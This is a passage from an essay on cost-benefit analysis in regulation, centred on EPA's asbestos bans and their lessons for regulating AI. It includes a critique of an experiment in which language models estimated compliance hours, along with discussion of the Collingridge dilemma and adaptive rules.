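Some of these changes had scientific reasons. The $190 figure drew on newer research as well as a lower discount rate, and estimates of the harm from air pollution are uncertain. But uncertainty is a reason to give a range, and leaving the value out affects the total in the same way as setting it at zero. Agencies also change their minds about particular rules. In *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*, Daly (2026) reports that EPA asked a court to strike down its own 2024 limit on soot, arguing that its previous leaders had wrongly ignored the cost to businesses, and that the judges refused. If a cost-benefit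 test were a binding veto, whoever set the official values could block many rules without arguing against them individually.

### Estimating the cost of AI rules

Governments have little experience of what AI rules cost. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examined an official assessment of proposed rules under California's privacy law. One rule would make companies assess the risks of processing personal data. After asking people in industry how long this would take, economists settled on 120 hours per business in the first year, or $6,768 at $56.40 an hour. The total would be $354 million if all 52,326 businesses under the privacy law had to comply, and $89 million if a quarter did. The economists averaged three such scenarios to get $207 million.

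A second rule would let consumers opt out of automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. The economists relied on their own judgement to estimate that each business would need 240 to 360 hours of programming to comply, and they put the total cost at $835 million in the first year.

Rinehart objects to the averaging and would assume that every business has to comply. He also points out that a small firm may have to hire a consultant at $148 an hour. Both are good reasons to think the official figure could be too low. But when he converts the official estimate for risk assessments into a ten-year total, his result of $4.4 to $7 billion is about ten times too high. The official estimate is $207 million for the first year and $31 to $62 million for each later year, which comes to about $0.5 to $0.7 billion over ten years at his 2 per cent discount rate. His other ten-year figures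 seem to contain the same error.

He then asked three language models, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours compliance would take. Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580 hours for the risk assessments in the first year, and ChatGPT estimated 90 to 250. He ran the same experiment on a proposed federal rule that would have required developers of the most advanced models to report to the government quarterly. The official estimate was 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 for each of 15 companies. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140.

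Rinehart takes the models' generally higher estimates as a sign that governments underestimate the burden. He may be right, and industry groups said the same about the federal rule, but the experiment adds little evidence. The models had not observed any company complying, and asking them to play a compliance officer may have encouraged high estimates. The three models also learned from much the same text, so their estimates are not independent. More capable models would reason better about the rule but would still lack records of the hours spent on compliance. A fairer test would have models estimate the costs of older rules whose actual costs are known but unpublished, then compare the two.

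Official estimates need checking too. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. The GAO found that one paperwork estimate was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by over 12 million hours. Paperwork is also the easiest effect of a rule to estimate. Paperwork hours don't measure the products a company abandons because of a rule, or the harm the rule prevents.

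### Building an idealised regulator

Many of these failures look avoidable. To help separate bad practice from problems that even an ideal regulator would face, we can start with the officials of 1989 and remove their faults one at a time. An ideal regulator serves only the public interest, reasons without error and has all available evidence.

Bias is the first fault to remove. In the asbestos case, EPA used the number of people exposed to brake dust to calculate the harm, then cited the same high exposure as a further reason for a ban. An unbiased official would count that exposure once, investigate dangerous substitutes as carefully as asbestos, and choose a discount rate without regard to the result it produces.

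The idealised regulator is also free of capture, which happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) explains why capture is common. A badly designed rule can be worth millions to a few large companies and cost everyone else a little, so the companies have much more reason to lobby. Even a regulator who resists pressure depends on interested parties for facts. GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) records that EPA received 10,847 comments on the second asbestos ban, but only 158 were unique, and those came largely from businesses, trade groups and campaigners. The idealised regulator avoids this problem because companies cannot hide what they know.

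The final correction is to remove calculation errors, such as discounting from the wrong date or multiplying a total by ten. These corrections would have greatly improved the first ban. EPA would probably have left shingles out, unless banning them had large benefits that it had failed to count, and would have banned asbestos brakes in new cars, for which safe substitutes already existed.

Replacement brakes would still have been difficult to assess, because nobody knew how many extra accidents they would cause. Even a regulator with all the available evidence could not have worked this out, because the evidence needed did not yet exist.

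### What an idealised regulator still cannot know

Two regulators can reason perfectly and still disagree about a probability. Suppose one thinks a new technology has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous and the other thinks 1 per cent, and that a dangerous technology has a 10 per cent chance of causing a visible accident each year. After five years without an accident, the first regulator's estimate falls to 13 per cent and the second's to 0.6 per cent. If a restriction is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds 5 per cent, the first regulator would still restrict the technology and the second would not. The first regulator's estimate would fall below 5 per cent only after about 15 years in total without an accident, and by then the technology may have changed completely.

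Kołacz, Quintavalla and Yalnazov divide technologies into risky and uncertain ones in *Who Should Regulate Disruptive Technology?*. A cheaper car engine that sometimes explodes is risky, because everyone knows what can go wrong and only the probability has to be found. They regard 3D printing as uncertain, because people cannot foresee all its uses or the harm these might do. They argue that the costs and benefits of an uncertain technology cannot be calculated, and that the regulatory choice depends on how much uncertainty people will tolerate. They would leave risky technologies to judges, because the parties to each case give them facts for free, and uncertain ones to legislatures, which are better at combining people's preferences.

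The division is helpful but too sharp. An analyst can often calculate the effects of some uses of a technology but not others. With an AI model, for example, they might be able to estimate the harm from ordinary coding errors but not from the model helping someone build a weapon. Judges also learn about harm mainly after it has happened. But Kołacz and colleagues seem right that a society cannot decide how much unknown danger to accept just by calculating better.

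Even a regulator who serves only the public interest still has to answer contested questions of value, such as how much future lives count, whether a poor person's dollar should count for more than a rich person's, and whether privacy can be given a dollar value. Careful people disagree about these questions without either side making a mistake, so reasoning correctly isn't enough to answer them.

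It is also hard to predict how companies will react to a rule, partly because they don't know themselves. EPA argued in 1989 that banning products without substitutes would lead companies to invent some. The judges agreed that bans can do this, but they wanted EPA to make a stronger case for banning products that had no substitute. Even an industry's own engineers can't tell a regulator what someone will invent in the next three years. Companies can also evade a rule, for example when a developer splits up its work to stay below a compute threshold.

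### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting for the missing evidence can make a technology harder to control. The British scholar David Collingridge argued that people know too little about a new technology to control it well, and that by the time they understand its harms, control has become hard because so many people depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes his argument and tests it against several decades of experience.

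The article finds the dilemma real but often manageable. A new technology may pose familiar dangers. A novel engine, for example, still emits known pollutants, which regulators know how to limit even if they don't understand the engine. Control tends to come late but then catch up. Estimated deaths from air pollution from American coal-fired power stations fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010, after officials had tightened the rules. In nuclear power and aviation, by contrast, the worst accidents are rare and complicated. Engineers in these fields build in several layers of protection, and a small number of competent organisations run the systems and learn from minor failures.

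According to the article, control is hardest when the way a technology does harm is new, when the harm depends on how people respond, or when the technology is a broad and poorly defined set of capabilities. General-purpose AI arguably fits all three. Some of its harms, such as fraud, are familiar, and regulators can deal with those much as they do now. For the others, they have no known pollutant to measure and no long record of small failures to study.

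Asbestos shows that control can come late even when a material's dangers are well understood. EPA announced its plans in 1979, lost in court in 1991 and issued a lasting ban in 2024, when hardly anyone still used the material. Some of the delay was political or legal, and an idealised regulator would have avoided it. But part of Collingridge's problem would remain even without lobbying. The eight chlorine plants still using asbestos were between 42 and 83 years old, and any regulator would have faced the cost of replacing equipment in working plants.

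### Ranges, later reviews and adaptive rules

One remedy is to publish a range instead of a single figure. This helps when the whole range leads to the same decision, as with the $72 to $106 million per life for shingles. It doesn't help in cases like the second asbestos ban, where the range runs from a small saving to a cost of $43 million. A legislature that wanted the test to serve as a veto would have to say whether a rule fails when any part of its range is negative, or only when all of it is. The first standard would block nearly every rule on a new technology, and the second very few. Published ranges can also be too narrow. EPA's ranges for the 1989 ban reflected different prices for substitutes but not the cancers or road accidents the substitutes might cause.

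Later review can correct a forecast, but only if someone has collected the evidence. When issuing a rule, a regulator could record how many accidents it expects the rule to prevent and how much it expects each company to spend, and then require companies to report the actual figures. Without these records, a reviewer has to rely on what people remember at companies that have already paid to comply. The reviewer should also be independent of the agency that wrote the rule, and preferably of the administration that wants to keep or abolish it.

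Another remedy is the planned revision that *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends. Where people are likely to get around a rule, the paper also favours measures that help society cope with the resulting harm. For AI-assisted cyberattacks, a government could restrict dangerous models and also pay for hospitals to keep backups.

Adaptive rules have drawbacks too. A company will hesitate to rebuild a plant that should last 40 years if the standard may change in three years. Regular revision therefore suits reporting duties and compute thresholds better than rules that require large permanent investments. Dickinson adds that American rulemaking has become so slow and legally risky that agencies often avoid revising their rules. A demanding cost-benefit test at every revision would make this worse. A legislature could reduce the problem by writing some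 adjustments into the law in advance, such as a reporting duty that ends after five years unless the reports reveal a set number of serious incidents.

### Regulating less, or removing the veto

People draw opposite conclusions from regulators' ignorance. Dickinson concludes that legislatures should usually do less. He argues that lawmakers cannot learn enough about a fast-moving technology, and that a premature rule can lock in early designs and protect established companies. He would rely on general laws about negligence, contracts and fraud, which judges can apply to new cases. He would also object to relying on an idealised regulator, because that compares imperfect markets with perfect officials.

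His argument works well where harm appears quickly and the victim can identify who caused it. For example, a person defamed by a chatbot can sue without a new statute. The argument works badly for a danger like asbestos. Gelman notes that the modern era of asbestos litigation began with a 1973 case, long after many workers had breathed the dust. He adds that even now workers' compensation pays only for disease, not for an increased risk of it. General law can therefore let a dangerous practice continue for decades while the victims are still healthy, and a legislature that waits for lawsuits to reveal the harm will learn of it too late to protect them.

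Whether to wait also depends on how much a later correction would cost. Suppose that restricting a technology now costs 10, and that there is a 20 per cent chance it is harmful. If it is harmful, it will do damage of 20 before anyone knows, and changing it then will cost another 10. Waiting therefore costs 6 on average, and Dickinson is right. If the damage is instead 30, and changing the technology costs 60 because the whole economy depends on it, waiting costs 18 on average and the early restriction is better.

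Critics of cost-benefit analysis conclude that a test this unreliable should not be able to block protective rules. The asbestos case is good evidence for this view, since the 1991 decision discouraged EPA for many years from banning other chemicals. But the uncertainty that makes it hard to prove a rule worthwhile also makes it hard to show that the rule does any good. The judges were right to ask whether replacement brakes would kill more drivers than asbestos killed mechanics, because any danger from the new brakes would have existed whether or not the law required a cost-benefit test.

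A cost-benefit veto could apply only when a rule fails by much more than the likely error. In 1989 it would have blocked the ban on asbestos shingles, which was expected to save a third of a life, unless EPA could show large benefits beyond the thirteen years it analyzed. It would have allowed the ban on asbestos brakes in new cars. Estimates for most proposed AI rules could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so the veto would block only those whose costs were many times their benefits. Legislators would have to decide on the rest without a reliable estimate.
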